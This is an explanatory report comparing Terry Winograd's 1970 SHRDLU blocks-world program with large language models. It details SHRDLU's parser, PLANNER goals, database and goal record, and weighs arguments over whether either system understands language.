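# SHRDLU, large language models and what it takes to understand language about a blocks world

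## What SHRDLU was, what a language model is, and what is in dispute

SHRDLU was a computer program that conversed in typed English about toy blocks on a table and moved them with a robot hand when asked. Terry Winograd wrote it between 1968 and 1970 for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The blocks, the table and the hand existed only in the computer's memory and as a drawing on a screen. Researchers call this kind of simulated setting a blocks world.

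Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also converse about blocks, and about nearly any other subject. They learn English from very large amounts of text, whereas Winograd programmed SHRDLU's knowledge of English by hand. Comparing the two raises the question of what a machine needs before it makes sense to say that it understands a sentence.

### The program and its table

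Winograd submitted the thesis on SHRDLU in August 1970, and MIT issued a revised version, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), the following February. In it, Winograd describes the machine as a PDP-10, a large time-shared computer, with a DEC 340 graphic display. On a later web page, *SHRDLU*, Winograd describes the display as attached to a PDP-6, the PDP-10's predecessor. The program had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to analyse a sentence and respond. Its name has no meaning and comes from ETAOIN SHRDLU, a run of letters on the keyboards of old typesetting machines, as Hesse explains in *SHRDLU* (2025), a web page that re-creates the program.

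The user sat at a teletype and watched the screen, where the hand moved at about the speed of a real robot arm. The table held five blocks, three pyramids and a box. There was no camera, so Winograd entered the position, shape and colour of every object beforehand, assuming that the robot had some sort of "eye".

The thesis includes a long sample conversation with comments on most of the exchanges, and *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* later reprinted a slightly different version, again with comments on most of them. The conversation opens with a request to pick up a big red block. A green block is standing on the red one, so SHRDLU finds a free space, moves the green block there, lifts the red one and prints OK. The user then types "grasp the pyramid". There are three pyramids, and SHRDLU replies I DON'T UNDERSTAND WHICH PYRAMID YOU MEAN. Shortly afterwards, one of the program's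 replies mentions the blue pyramid in the box. When the user next asks what is supporting "the pyramid", SHRDLU can interpret the phrase and prints THE BOX.

SHRDLU handles pronouns similarly. The user asks for a block taller than the one SHRDLU is holding and adds "put it into the box". "It" could mean either block, so the program prints its interpretation before acting: "I ASSUME YOU MEAN THE BLOCK WHICH IS TALLER ..."

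SHRDLU can also answer questions about its own actions. In one exchange, the user asks why it picked up a small pyramid, and it answers TO GET RID OF IT. Each time the user asks why again, SHRDLU gives the goal behind the previous one: it got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, and it cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one as part of building a stack. Its last answer is BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO.

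The user starts a question with "does a steeple", and SHRDLU interrupts because "steeple" is not in its dictionary. The user defines a steeple as "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid". SHRDLU prints I UNDERSTAND, reports that there are no steeples at the moment, and builds one on request. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), a paper on machines that learn as children do, states that SHRDLU did not learn new words or their meanings. The steeple is a small exception, since its definition only combines words the program already had.

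### How a language model is built

A large language model is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. The input is text cut into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The output is the probability, for each token in a fixed vocabulary, that it comes next. After "The red block is on the", a well-trained network gives "table" a high probability and "because" a very low one.

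Such predictions cover more than single words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) point out that they also fix the probability of any whole string of tokens. One multiplies them together:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the bar means "given". A network that computed all these factors correctly would give the exact probability of any piece of text.

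Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the training. The network encodes each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the preceding text to predict the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next, then adjusts the weights so that this token becomes more probable in that context and others less so. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models and writes it as an average over the text:

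loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training lowers the average over a very large body of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that GPT-3, a model from 2020, has more than a hundred billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words. Nobody writes a grammar or a dictionary for the network at any stage.

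To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. The context window is the stretch of text the network can process at one time. A model trained in this way has no other memory of a conversation. *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (2025), a medical paper that briefly describes the method, explains that the entire conversation goes back in as context for each new response. If a user moves a block in the third message and asks about it in the tenth, the model can answer only because the third message is still part of its input.

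A network trained only on prediction continues text. To get it to do what users ask, developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and often on people's judgements of which answers are better. Many recent models are also trained to reason. They write out intermediate steps before answering, and the training program rewards correct answers, typically on mathematics or programming tasks that a computer can check. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) tries this method on next-token prediction itself. The model reasons in writing about what the next token will be and is rewarded only if it is right.

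Some models can also call tools, such as a calculator or a program that moves blocks. *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. The model produces a special token that stands for the tool, then pauses ordinary text generation while it fills in the tool's inputs. The tool runs, its result goes into the text, and the model continues writing.

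### Where each system keeps its blocks

SHRDLU drew its knowledge of English from a grammar and a dictionary that Winograd wrote, and its knowledge of the table from a database of simple statements. For example, separate statements record that the object B1 is a block, that it is red, and that it supports the pyramid B2. The whole starting database for the sample conversation fits on one page of the thesis. It is a complete record of the objects' positions, which is why the program can contradict the user. When the user says that five blocks were to the left of the box at an earlier moment, SHRDLU prints NO, ONLY FOUR OF THEM, and lists the four.

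A language model has no such page. Anything it has learned about blocks in general is spread across its weights, and any information it has about this particular table must come from the text in its context window. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that the two systems differ in how easily people can inspect them. The programmer gave SHRDLU's symbols and rules their interpretation, while a large trained network is close to a black box, even for the people who built it.

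The contrast holds only if the language model has no database, and it is easy to give it one. Hesse gave several GPT models the state of SHRDLU's table as structured data, along with tools to move the hand, grasp and let go. *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes a test without a database, in which Claude was only asked to pretend that it had access to a blocks world. When told to put a block on a pyramid, Claude answered that the block would fall off, although there was no simulation behind the conversation.

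These set-ups test different abilities. A model given Hesse's data can answer well without keeping its own record, because the input already contains one. In the pretended version, the model has to supply everything, but there are hardly any facts about the blocks' positions for it to get wrong.

### Modelling and meaning

In this report, a world model is a set of states inside a system that correspond to states of some domain and that the system uses to predict, answer or act. Modelling means having a world model, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it. SHRDLU clearly had one. Winograd described "a detailed world model" that covered the current state of the blocks and the ways of changing it.

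Semantics is the relation between words and the things they are about, which allows a sentence to be true or false of those things. One part of semantics is reference, the link between a word or phrase and the particular thing it picks out. For example, "the blue pyramid" refers to one pyramid on the table.

A program that models a world may still lack semantics, and the colour of a block in SHRDLU shows why. SHRDLU's database has one entry giving the colour of B1 as RED and another listing RED as a colour. When the user types "red", the program uses its dictionary to find the symbol RED, then looks for objects with that colour entry. If the hand moves B1, the program updates the entry for its position and keeps the entry for its colour, so the record stays correct.

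If a programmer replaced the internal symbol RED with XQ7 everywhere in the program and left the English words alone, SHRDLU would behave exactly as before. What makes the symbol stand for redness rather than for being made of oak? The program has never received light from anything red. It has a label, some objects that carry the label, and rules for using it. The connection with redness seems to come from Winograd, who chose the label, and from the user, who knows what "red" means. One can reply that in a simulated world "red" has nothing to refer to beyond the label. But then the word doesn't mean quite the same thing in the conversation as it does when a person asks for a red brick.

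SHRDLU seems to lack grounding, a connection between its symbols and the things they stand for that does not depend on a human interpreting them. Language models have a version of the same problem. Their training data includes a vast number of sentences containing the word "red", and the vectors they compute for it reflect how people use it, but a model trained only on text has had no sensory input from red things.

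### The views

One view is that SHRDLU understood its small world. Winograd set out to write a program that could "actually understand language", and held that this was impossible unless the computer also had knowledge of the subject under discussion. The thesis often puts "understand" in quotation marks, which hedges the claim. Still, someone who takes this view can point out that, when given a request, the program finds the right block, clears whatever is in the way, and can give its reasons afterwards. They may ask what more understanding a sentence about blocks would involve.

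Another view is that a closed toy world leaves out the things that understanding is for. SHRDLU's table is a micro-world, a tiny domain chosen so that a program can have complete knowledge of it. The Universe of Discourse quotes at length from a 1985 book by the philosopher John Haugeland, who argued that a micro-world "simply eliminates" the essential questions of artificial intelligence. On this view, SHRDLU's fluency is real, but it is evidence of how little the blocks world requires of a program.

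The third view is that language models understand, because predicting text well requires modelling what the text describes. *Language models imply world models* (2026), a second post from the blog The Universe of Discourse, makes much of this case with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. A reader needs to know roughly how big boxes and pens are to see that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen". The post concludes that a language model that speaks coherently probably has something like a model of a substantial part of the world. Getting from modelling the world to understanding takes a further step.

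Even if a system has a model of a world, its symbols may still lack meaning, and this doubt applies to both SHRDLU and language models. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that critics can accuse an older program of shuffling meaningless symbols and a language model of shuffling meaningless vectors, and that fluency alone does not settle whether either one refers to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can meet this challenge, but say they are not claiming that the models understand.

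It is possible to hold more than one of these views. Someone who credits SHRDLU with understanding because it modelled its blocks has a reason to credit a language model too, if it turns out to model them. Haugeland's complaint concerns the smallness of the world, and a system trained on text about everything may escape it. The disagreement comes down to four points:

1. How well language models do on SHRDLU's own dialogue. If a current model could not manage eight objects and a box, it would be hard to maintain that it understands talk about blocks better than a program from 1970 did.
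2. Whether they can track and plan over many moves. In a short conversation a plausible sentence will often also be a true one. After fifty moves, a system without an accurate record of the table will start to put blocks in the wrong places.
3. Whether there is a model of the situation inside the network. Correct answers might come from an internal record of where things are or from familiarity with how such conversations usually go. With SHRDLU one can read the database, but with a network researchers have to find out whether there is anything of the kind to read.
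4. Whether modelling a world is enough for words to mean anything. Better scores on block puzzles will not decide this, because the puzzle about RED arises even for a program whose every answer is correct.

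## The case that SHRDLU understood its blocks

The case that SHRDLU understood its blocks rests on how it got from a typed sentence to a reply. Its conversation alone is not enough evidence, because a program can produce good answers by a trick. Winograd described the process at length in his thesis and more briefly in a 1973 chapter, *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, which gives many of the program's symbols more readable names.

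SHRDLU has three main parts. A parser finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, a set of semantic routines works out what its words and phrases mean, and a deductive system looks up facts, draws conclusions and makes plans. Their work overlaps. The parser can call the semantic routines halfway through a sentence, and the semantic routines can call the deductive system to check the current state of the table. Ben-Avi, in the course notes *Shrdlu - Detailed comments*, compares the arrangement to a committee of specialists without a chairman, and writes that it works because the subject is too narrow for the committee to stray far from it.

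### The record of the table

The database stores each fact as a list, with the name of a relation followed by the things it relates. (SUPPORT B1 B2) means that the block B1 supports the pyramid B2. (AT B1 (LOCATION 100 100 0)) gives the position of B1's front lower left corner in a space that runs from 0 to 1200 in each direction. The blocks never turn, so this corner and the block's dimensions determine the space it fills.

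The program stores some facts about the table and computes others. Winograd had it store support and containment because they matter whenever the hand moves something. Whether one block is behind another matters less often, so the program computes that from their positions. The rule for support is crude. An object rests on whatever is directly below its centre of gravity, so it can have only one support, and the program would not record that two pillars hold up a bridge.

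When the hand moves an object, the object gets a new AT entry, and this sets off procedures that correct the other entries. One deletes the statement that the box contains the object. Another finds what the object is now resting on and, if that is the box or something already in the box, records that the object is in the box. So if the hand lifts a pyramid from the floor of the box and sets it on a block inside, the database still lists the pyramid as in the box.

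This way of handling change was a deliberate departure from the logical systems of the time. In a system that works only by proof, "Z is on W" cannot be an axiom because it may stop being true, so the statement has to specify a state, as in "Z is on W in state S." After the robot moves another block, the system has to prove that Z is still on W, and the proof may have to go back through every earlier move. SHRDLU treats its database as the present state of the world. After each move, it erases what has become false, adds what has become true, and leaves the rest unchanged.

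The record therefore stays accurate. After a hundred moves, the entry for an untouched block is unchanged, and the entry for a block that the hand has moved every time is just as exact. Winograd also made the robot's actions the only events on the table, so nothing else can move a block and leave the database out of date.

### From a phrase to a search

SHRDLU's deductive system runs on Micro-Planner, a partial version of PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT. In PLANNER, the programmer can state a goal instead of writing out the steps to reach it, as most programming languages require. The system looks in the database for a fact that satisfies the goal. If it finds none, it can run a procedure that deduces the fact or makes it true.

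SHRDLU turns English into PLANNER programs. Winograd's example, "a red cube which supports a pyramid", becomes five goals. A question mark in a goal marks a place where the program still has to find an object.

| Goal | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| (IS ?X1 BLOCK) | some object, X1, is a block |
| (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED) | X1 is red |
| (EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1) | X1 has the same width, depth and height |
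| (IS ?X2 PYRAMID) | some object, X2, is a pyramid |
| (SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2) | X1 supports X2 |

At the start of the sample conversation, the table has two red blocks, a large one called B6 and a small cube called B1. Suppose PLANNER tries B6 first. B6 is a block and it is red, but it is not a cube, so the EQUIDIMENSIONAL goal fails. PLANNER goes back to its last choice, B6, and tries another block. With B1, the goals for block, colour and shape all succeed. PLANNER now needs a pyramid. If it picks the blue one, B4, the SUPPORT goal fails, because B4 is in the box. PLANNER goes back again, but only as far as the choice of pyramid, so it keeps B1. When it reaches the green pyramid, B2, it finds (SUPPORT B1 B2) in the database and the search ends.

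This going back is called backtracking. PLANNER does it automatically, so it doesn't appear in any of the five goals. Winograd expected readers to object that the meaning of a simple phrase can't contain loops and conditional tests. He replied that a suitable programming language hides them, so the program looks about as simple as the phrase.

Other phrases need small changes. For "which supports three pyramids", the program has to find three pyramids that X1 supports. For "which supports no pyramids", it looks for a pyramid that X1 supports, and the phrase fits if the search fails. For "which supports every pyramid", it looks for a pyramid that X1 does *not* support, and the phrase fits if there isn't one. In logical notation, this last condition is ¬∃y (pyramid(y) ∧ ¬supports(x, y)).

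In the "no" and "every" cases, the program treats its failure to find something as proof that it doesn't exist. Ben-Avi points out that SHRDLU's reasoning cannot distinguish a statement that is known to be false from one whose truth is unknown. This does little harm when the program has a complete record of the table, but a robot that could see only half of the table would constantly need the distinction.

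The same five goals can serve in a command, a question or a statement. In a command, the search supplies the object to act on. If the program puts a particular object in place of X1 beforehand, the search tests whether the description fits that object. A statement can add a procedure for later use. In the 1973 version of the conversation, the user says "the blue pyramid is mine", then claims to own all blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU turns the second sentence into two new rules. When the user asks "do i own the box?", it prints NO, because the box supports the blue pyramid. When asked whether the user owns anything in the box, it names the blue block and the blue pyramid.

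One can trace each of these answers to its source. SHRDLU answered NO about the box because of one entry in the database and one rule the user supplied, and the rule would not have applied if the pyramid had been elsewhere. Nobody had told SHRDLU who owned the blue block, so it worked that out from the block's colour and the absence of a pyramid on top of it.

### Goals, and the answers to "why" and "how"

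Some of SHRDLU's concepts are procedures for doing things. The procedure for CLEARTOP, which roughly means "clear off", begins by checking whether the object X supports anything. If it supports Y, the program gets rid of Y and checks again. Once X supports nothing, the program records that its top is clear. Getting rid of something is also a procedure, in which the program tries to put the object on the table and, if that fails, puts it on anything else.

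A goal such as (CLEARTOP B1) is already met if the database contains it. Otherwise PLANNER runs the procedure that makes it true. The program therefore uses the same concept of a clear top to describe the table and to change it.

The procedure for GRASP first checks that the object is something the hand can pick up, and then whether the hand is already holding it. If the hand is holding something else, the program gets rid of that. It then clears the top of the object it wants, moves the hand there and takes hold. Suppose the user asks for B1 while the hand is holding B2. Partway through, the program has five unfinished goals, each of which it set up in order to achieve the one above:

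| Unfinished goal | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| (GRASP B1) | the user asked for B1 |
| (GET-RID-OF B2) | the hand can hold only one thing |
| (PUTON B2 TABLE1) | the table is the first place to try |
| (PUT B2 (453 201 0)) | the program has found a free space there |
| (MOVEHAND (553 301 100)) | the hand has to carry B2 to that space |

The coordinates in the last two rows differ because one set is for B2's corner and the other is for the hand. The hand holds an object by the centre of its top, so the numbers fit an object 200 units wide, 200 deep and 100 high.

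When B2 is out of the way, the program returns to GRASP and clears the top of B1. To remove an object standing on B1, the program has to grasp it, so GRASP ends up calling itself for that object. All this happens before anything moves on the screen. MOVEHAND only adds a movement to a plan. If a later step fails, PLANNER removes the movement and tries something else, such as a different place to put B2. A port of SHRDLU to Common Lisp prints the movements as text, and its sample output for "pick up a big red block" begins with the hand grasping B7, the green block on top of the red one.

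SHRDLU answers a "why" question by going up the list of goals. If the user asks why it put B2 on the table, the answer is one row up, where the goal is to get rid of B2. Another "why" leads to the goal of grasping B1. The program would describe B1 by its shape, size and colour, since "B1" would mean nothing to the user. It answers a "how" question by going down the list to the goals it set up directly for that action. For example, if the user asks how it got rid of B2, the answer is by putting it on the table.

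Users ask these questions after the goals are finished, so SHRDLU has to keep a record. For each important action it stores a start time, an end time and a reason, which is the nearest recorded goal above it. The clock advances by one with each movement. If the goal came directly from the user, SHRDLU stores a special symbol instead of a reason, and this symbol produces the reply BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO.

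When the user asks how SHRDLU built its stack of three blocks, SHRDLU says that it placed the red block, the green cube and the red cube, letting go of each one. It doesn't mention moving the green pyramid, although the user has just been asking why it did that. SHRDLU answers a "how" question by listing the steps of an action but not the smaller steps within them, and moving the pyramid was a step within one of the three placings.

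The record omits small steps, but the program can often infer them. If it has a record of putting a block somewhere, it can conclude that it picked the block up first. It also keeps a separate list of every object's movements, which it can use to work out where things were at any earlier time, for example that the red cube supported the green pyramid before the hand cleared the cube.

How sensible a program sounds depends partly on what it records. *Memory Model for a Robot* (Perkins, 1974) describes MAX, a Stanford program that handled the same conversation but recorded its actions in far more detail. When asked how it built the stack, MAX prints a long series of hand movements with coordinates. One of its answers to "why did you do that?" is that it did so to move its hand from one location to another, which is true but not something anyone would want to know. SHRDLU's answers sound more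 like a person's because Winograd had it record goals about as broad as the ones people mention.

### The grammar and the dictionary

Before SHRDLU can search for anything, it has to group the words that belong together. Winograd wrote the grammar as a set of programs in PROGRAMMAR, a language designed for the purpose. One program handles clauses, another handles noun groups such as "the three big red dogs", and so on. Each checks whether the next words could form a unit of its kind, and may call the others to handle the parts.

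With a grammar of this kind, a single word can change what the parser does. The word "and" starts a program that looks for another unit like the one just finished. After "the giraffe ate the apples and", it looks for another noun, and finds one if the next word is "peaches". If the sentence continues "drank the vodka", that search fails and the program looks for another unit like "ate the apples".

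The theory behind the grammar came from the linguist M. A. K. Halliday at the University of London. Winograd complained in his thesis that most linguists studied how to arrange words into correct sentences and left the meaning for later. Halliday's systemic grammar describes a sentence by the choices a speaker makes to convey something. An independent clause has to be declarative, imperative or interrogative, and an interrogative clause has to be either a yes-no question or one with a word like "where". On this analysis, "Sally saw the squirrel" and "Did Sally see the squirrel?" share most of their features and differ in one choice.

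SHRDLU's parser labels each unit of a sentence with its features, which suits a program that has to act on the sentences it analyses. The semantic routines can look for a label such as QUESTION without examining the word order again. They also have to allow for the difference between a sentence's form and its use. When the user asks SHRDLU to stack the two red blocks and a third object, the request begins "will you please" and has the form of a question, but SHRDLU responds by building the stack.

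A dictionary entry in SHRDLU is also a small program, though the simplest entries look like lists. The entry for "cube" defines it as a block with equal dimensions and gives it two rough categories, "manipulable" and "rectangular". Winograd calls such categories semantic markers, and the program uses them to reject bad combinations without a search. When the user asks "can the table pick up blocks?", SHRDLU prints NO because "pick up" requires an animate subject and "table" is marked inanimate.

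Markers also help the program choose between meanings of a word. The entry for "contain" covers both a box that has a cube inside it and a stack that has a cube as one of its parts. The program chooses between these meanings by checking whether the subject is a container or something built out of other objects.

Other words need more elaborate programs. "One" has no fixed description, so its program looks back through the conversation. In "a big red block and a little one", the program has to carry over "red" and "block" but leave out "big". The program for "the" looks for a single object that fits the description. If several objects fit, it checks whether one of them was mentioned recently. That is why SHRDLU rejects "grasp the pyramid" at first and accepts "the pyramid" three sentences later.

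SHRDLU's program for interpreting the word "it" uses a little knowledge about people. In the thesis version, the user asks a convoluted question, and SHRDLU answers YES, THE GREEN PYRAMID. The user then asks "what color is it?" The green pyramid is the most recent thing mentioned, but nobody would ask for the colour of something they have just heard called green. SHRDLU therefore skips the pyramid, chooses another object from the question, and prints RED. According to Winograd, it would have chosen the pyramid if the user had asked "what size is it?" Winograd admitted that the program has only a very simple model of what its user knows, but here that model is enough to avoid a silly answer.

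### Reading a sentence against the table

The parts of the program work together to interpret the request "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". Grammar allows two readings. The hand could be meant to take a blue pyramid that is already on a block and put it in the box, or to put the pyramid onto a block that is in the box.

The parser starts with "put". A sentence that starts with a verb in this form is usually an imperative, and after "put" the parser looks for a noun group that identifies what to move. A noun group can include descriptions after the noun, so the parser at first takes in as much as it can, "the blue pyramid on the block", and still has "in the box" left to parse.

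The semantic routines immediately check this proposal. The word "the" implies a particular object, so they call the deductive system to look for a blue pyramid that is on the block. The search fails because, at this point in the conversation, the blue pyramid is on the floor of the box, next to a blue block. The parser goes back and shortens the noun group to "the blue pyramid", which matches only one object. It then takes "on the block in the box" as a single phrase that says where to put the pyramid. This also makes sense, since there is just one block in the box. The hand moves the pyramid onto the block, and SHRDLU prints OK but gives the user no sign that it registered the ambiguity in the sentence.

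If the pyramid had been on the block under discussion, outside the box, the first proposal would have passed the check. SHRDLU would then have read the same words the other way and put the pyramid in the box. Its analysis of the sentence depends on where the objects are, as a person's would. Ben-Avi adds that the result also depends on the last phrase. If the user had typed only "put the blue pyramid on the block", the parser would have taken "on the block" as the destination, because "put" needs one and no other phrase supplied it.

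This example is probably the best evidence in SHRDLU's favour. A program that matched sentences to ready-made replies could print OK here, but it wouldn't interpret the sentence differently if somebody rearranged the blocks.

### Sentences as programs

In the 1973 chapter, Winograd extends this design to language in general, proposing that we can regard all use of language as "a way of activating procedures within the hearer". On this view, a sentence is a kind of program that the hearer runs. The program may be a search, as with a question, or a plan for moving things, or an instruction to store something. The speaker has only indirect control over the result, since a hearer with other knowledge or goals may respond in a way the speaker did not intend. The view that the meaning of a word or sentence is the procedure it sets off in the hearer is called procedural semantics.

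Winograd combined it with the idea that concepts get their meaning from one another. People sort furniture into chairs, stools and benches, but they can't define these exactly and are sometimes unsure which word to use. Winograd thought it was a mistake to look for basic elements of meaning from which all the others could be built. In SHRDLU, the procedures connect the concepts to one another. CLEARTOP calls GET-RID-OF, which calls PUTON, which leads to GRASP, which may call CLEARTOP again.

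Someone who holds this view can answer the puzzle about the symbol RED by saying that its meaning lies in what the program does with it, so renaming it XQ7 would change nothing. This answer is more convincing for SUPPORT than for RED, because SHRDLU uses SUPPORT to plan, clear blocks, interpret sentences and reconstruct the past. It can do little more with RED than check whether an object has the label, and that check would work equally well if the label stood for a smell. The philosopher Jerry Fodor later attacked procedural semantics as a whole.

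Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, says that the most obvious test of whether a program has understood is conversation. If someone answers a question, one can usually tell whether they understood it, even when the answer is wrong. If they carry out a request or try to, they understood the request. If they are told a fact and later do something that depends on knowing it, they understood that as well. SHRDLU does all three in its conversation. It identifies the contents of the box, builds stacks on request, and uses what the user said about owning blocks to answer questions about them.

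In the same lecture, Winograd explains why this test can mislead. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, imitates a psychiatrist by matching patterns in what the user types. Typing "I am very lonely" produces a question about how long the user has been very lonely, and typing "I am therefore I think" produces "How long have you been therefore you think". Any mention of a mother can trigger a question about the user's family, even in a sentence about a prince whose mother is the queen. People who don't try such sentences can easily believe that ELIZA understands them. Winograd concludes that how good a response looks is not a reliable measure of understanding, because it may come from "a special purpose trick".

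The conversation therefore has to be judged together with the mechanism, and some of SHRDLU's replies are better evidence of understanding than others. When the user types "thank you" at the end, SHRDLU prints YOU'RE WELCOME! This is a fixed response to a fixed phrase, like ELIZA's. A little earlier, the user asks "why did you drop it?" about a block that SHRDLU never dropped. ELIZA could only have rearranged the words of the question, but SHRDLU searches its record of events, finds no such event, and prints I CAN'T EXPLAIN A NON-EXISTENT EVENT. To give that reply for the right reason, a program needs a memory of what it has done and a way to connect the question to that memory.

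Perkins observes that Winograd chose the questions in the sample conversation so that every second or third would raise a new problem for the program's way of representing things. The conversation therefore shows well what SHRDLU could do, but we can't infer from it how often the program would have coped with a stranger's questions. This is less of a problem for the argument from the program's mechanism. If SHRDLU finds the referent of "the blue pyramid" by searching a correct record of the table, it will do so in sentences Winograd never tried, as long as its grammar and dictionary can handle them.

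Winograd accepted examining a program's internal structures as a test of understanding for some systems other than SHRDLU. MARGIE, a program by students of Roger Schank at Stanford, took in sentences and drew conclusions from them without carrying on a conversation. According to the lecture, a scientist tests such a program by examining the structures it has built. A critic might call this a weak test, because the programmer has to open the program to see whether it passed. With SHRDLU, one can both hold a conversation and examine the structures, and the two kinds of evidence support each other.

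### Two pyramids

In his comments on the conversation, Winograd also points out a limit to SHRDLU's knowledge. When the user asks "can a pyramid be supported by a block?", the program prints YES because it finds an example on the table. When the user asks "can a pyramid support a pyramid?", it prints I DON'T KNOW. It finds no example, and the semantic markers, which ruled out a table picking up blocks, do not rule out this combination. To answer, the program would have to examine its own procedures for moving objects, and Winograd notes that it cannot do this, even though these procedures determine what it can do.

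The user then types "stack up two pyramids", and SHRDLU prints I CAN'T. The only comment in the thesis is "The robot tries and fails." Almost certainly, a goal in the robot's plan failed. It is very unlikely that a simulated pyramid slid off the point of another, because Winograd says that the only events in the blocks world are the robot's own actions, so nothing can fall. The robot also plans the whole action before it moves anything. The procedure for letting go of an object fails unless something is supporting the object, and the procedure for putting an object somewhere fails unless the space is free. The sample procedures printed in the thesis do not include the one for stacking, so we can't say which goal failed.

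SHRDLU's behaviour reflects the fact that pyramids do not stack, but the program contains no statement of that fact that it could use in an answer. In this respect it resembles a person who can ride a bicycle but cannot explain how they balance. The comparison is generous to SHRDLU, because most people who had failed to balance one pyramid on another could say that the top was pointed.

Perkins's program MAX did better. When asked the same question, it also found no example, so it tried the action in an "imaginary world", a temporary copy of its model that it could change without moving the real blocks. The attempt failed, and MAX answered NO, on the grounds that a block with a pointed top does not support any object. MAX's task was easier in one respect, because it received its questions in a formal notation and Perkins added the English afterwards. But unlike SHRDLU, it could draw a general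 conclusion from a failed plan. In the procedures that Winograd printed, the instruction to record an event comes at the end, so an attempt that fails before then is not recorded. If the user had repeated the question about pyramids straight after I CAN'T, SHRDLU would presumably have printed I DON'T KNOW again.

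## The case that a blocks world leaves out what understanding needs

Critics of SHRDLU can accept that it found its answers by searching a correct record of the table. They object that it could handle little beyond the conversation Winograd had prepared, that its methods would fail in a larger world, and that a world of only blocks leaves out most of what people draw on when they understand each other. More programming might have fixed the first problem, and faster computers might have helped with the second, but neither would solve the third.

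### A conversation prepared line by line

SHRDLU was less ready for general use than its sample conversation suggests. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd (1991) says that he had worked through the dialogue "line by line". A question from outside it had only some chance of getting an answer, though a good chance if it was close to a prepared question in form and content. Nobody tried to make a version that other people could use to move blocks, because researchers were under pressure to produce demonstrations. Winograd thought that AI suffered a lot from this pressure. It led to "Potemkin villages", programs that looked good in the demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally.

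*SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page of recollections from people who used the program or tried to revive it, contains conflicting accounts of how reliable it was. Henry Baker, who saw SHRDLU running at MIT, remembers that it crashed "a lot". Vaughan Pratt could not get sensible responses from it in 1974, and recalls that one member of Winograd's thesis committee never had the chance to try it. But Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, says that the original "ran like a top" and that the version he and others rewrote in about 1972 was "utterly robust". At least a couple of dozen copies went out to people who asked. Parts of the program depended on MIT's operating system, and McDonald blames the later trouble on changes to that system.

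McDonald and Winograd could both be right, since a program can run all day without crashing and still reject most of what a stranger types. Only the rejected sentences matter for the argument about understanding.

Later programmers had to rebuild SHRDLU to find out what it could do. Hesse reports that the surviving source code reproduces only part of the conversation. A student port to Common Lisp scored 13 out of 41 on Winograd's inputs, probably because of the version of the code the students started from. According to *SHRDLU resurrection*, the port accepts the request to stack up three objects if the user leaves out "will you please", but it stacks only two.

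In *Processing SHRDLU demo sentence "Why?" with NLI-GO* (2022), the programmer Patrick van Bergen describes his attempt to reproduce all 44 exchanges from SHRDLU's demo in NLI-GO, a new system of his own that lets people query a database in ordinary language. The 25th exchange, in which the user types only "why?" and SHRDLU prints TO GET RID OF IT, took him four months.

The program first has to supply the missing words by copying part of the previous question, "when did you pick it up?", to get "why did you pick it up?" The word "it" then has to keep its earlier referent. At one stage NLI-GO worked out the referent afresh and identified "it" as SHRDLU. Finally, the reply has to use "it" too, because "to get rid of the green pyramid" sounds wrong when the pyramid is already the topic. Van Bergen handled this with centering theory, which describes how one object stays at the centre of attention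 from sentence to sentence. The changes broke several exchanges that had worked before, and he called the new framework "not at all robust". He completed the whole conversation in June 2023.

Four months of work on one word suggests that SHRDLU's performance was no simple trick, but if each new phrasing needs new work from the programmer, much of the understanding seems to be the programmer's. A person who understands "why did you pick it up?" also understands "what did you do that for?" without being reprogrammed. The project page for NLI-GO points users to a file of the sentences it can handle and tells them to try others "to see if they work".

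Someone defending SHRDLU can answer that a tourist with two hundred words of Italian understands some Italian. The tourist fails with most sentences, often over trivial differences in wording, but when they buy the right train ticket, we don't say they only appeared to understand the clerk. I think this is a fair reply, and that SHRDLU's fragility limits how much it understood, not whether it understood at all. But the fragility weakens the conversation as evidence, because Winograd chose the sentences.

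### More objects, more combinations

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. His survey appeared with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). It harshly criticized most attempts to build general-purpose robots and programs, and British funding for the field suffered for almost a decade. But Lighthill added a postscript on Winograd's thesis, which he called "exceptionally good" and a pleasure to read. He valued it mainly for what it suggested about how people process language.

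He found the thesis discouraging as a step towards machines that converse about the world. It had taken a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table top. Extending the methods to a much wider subject "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

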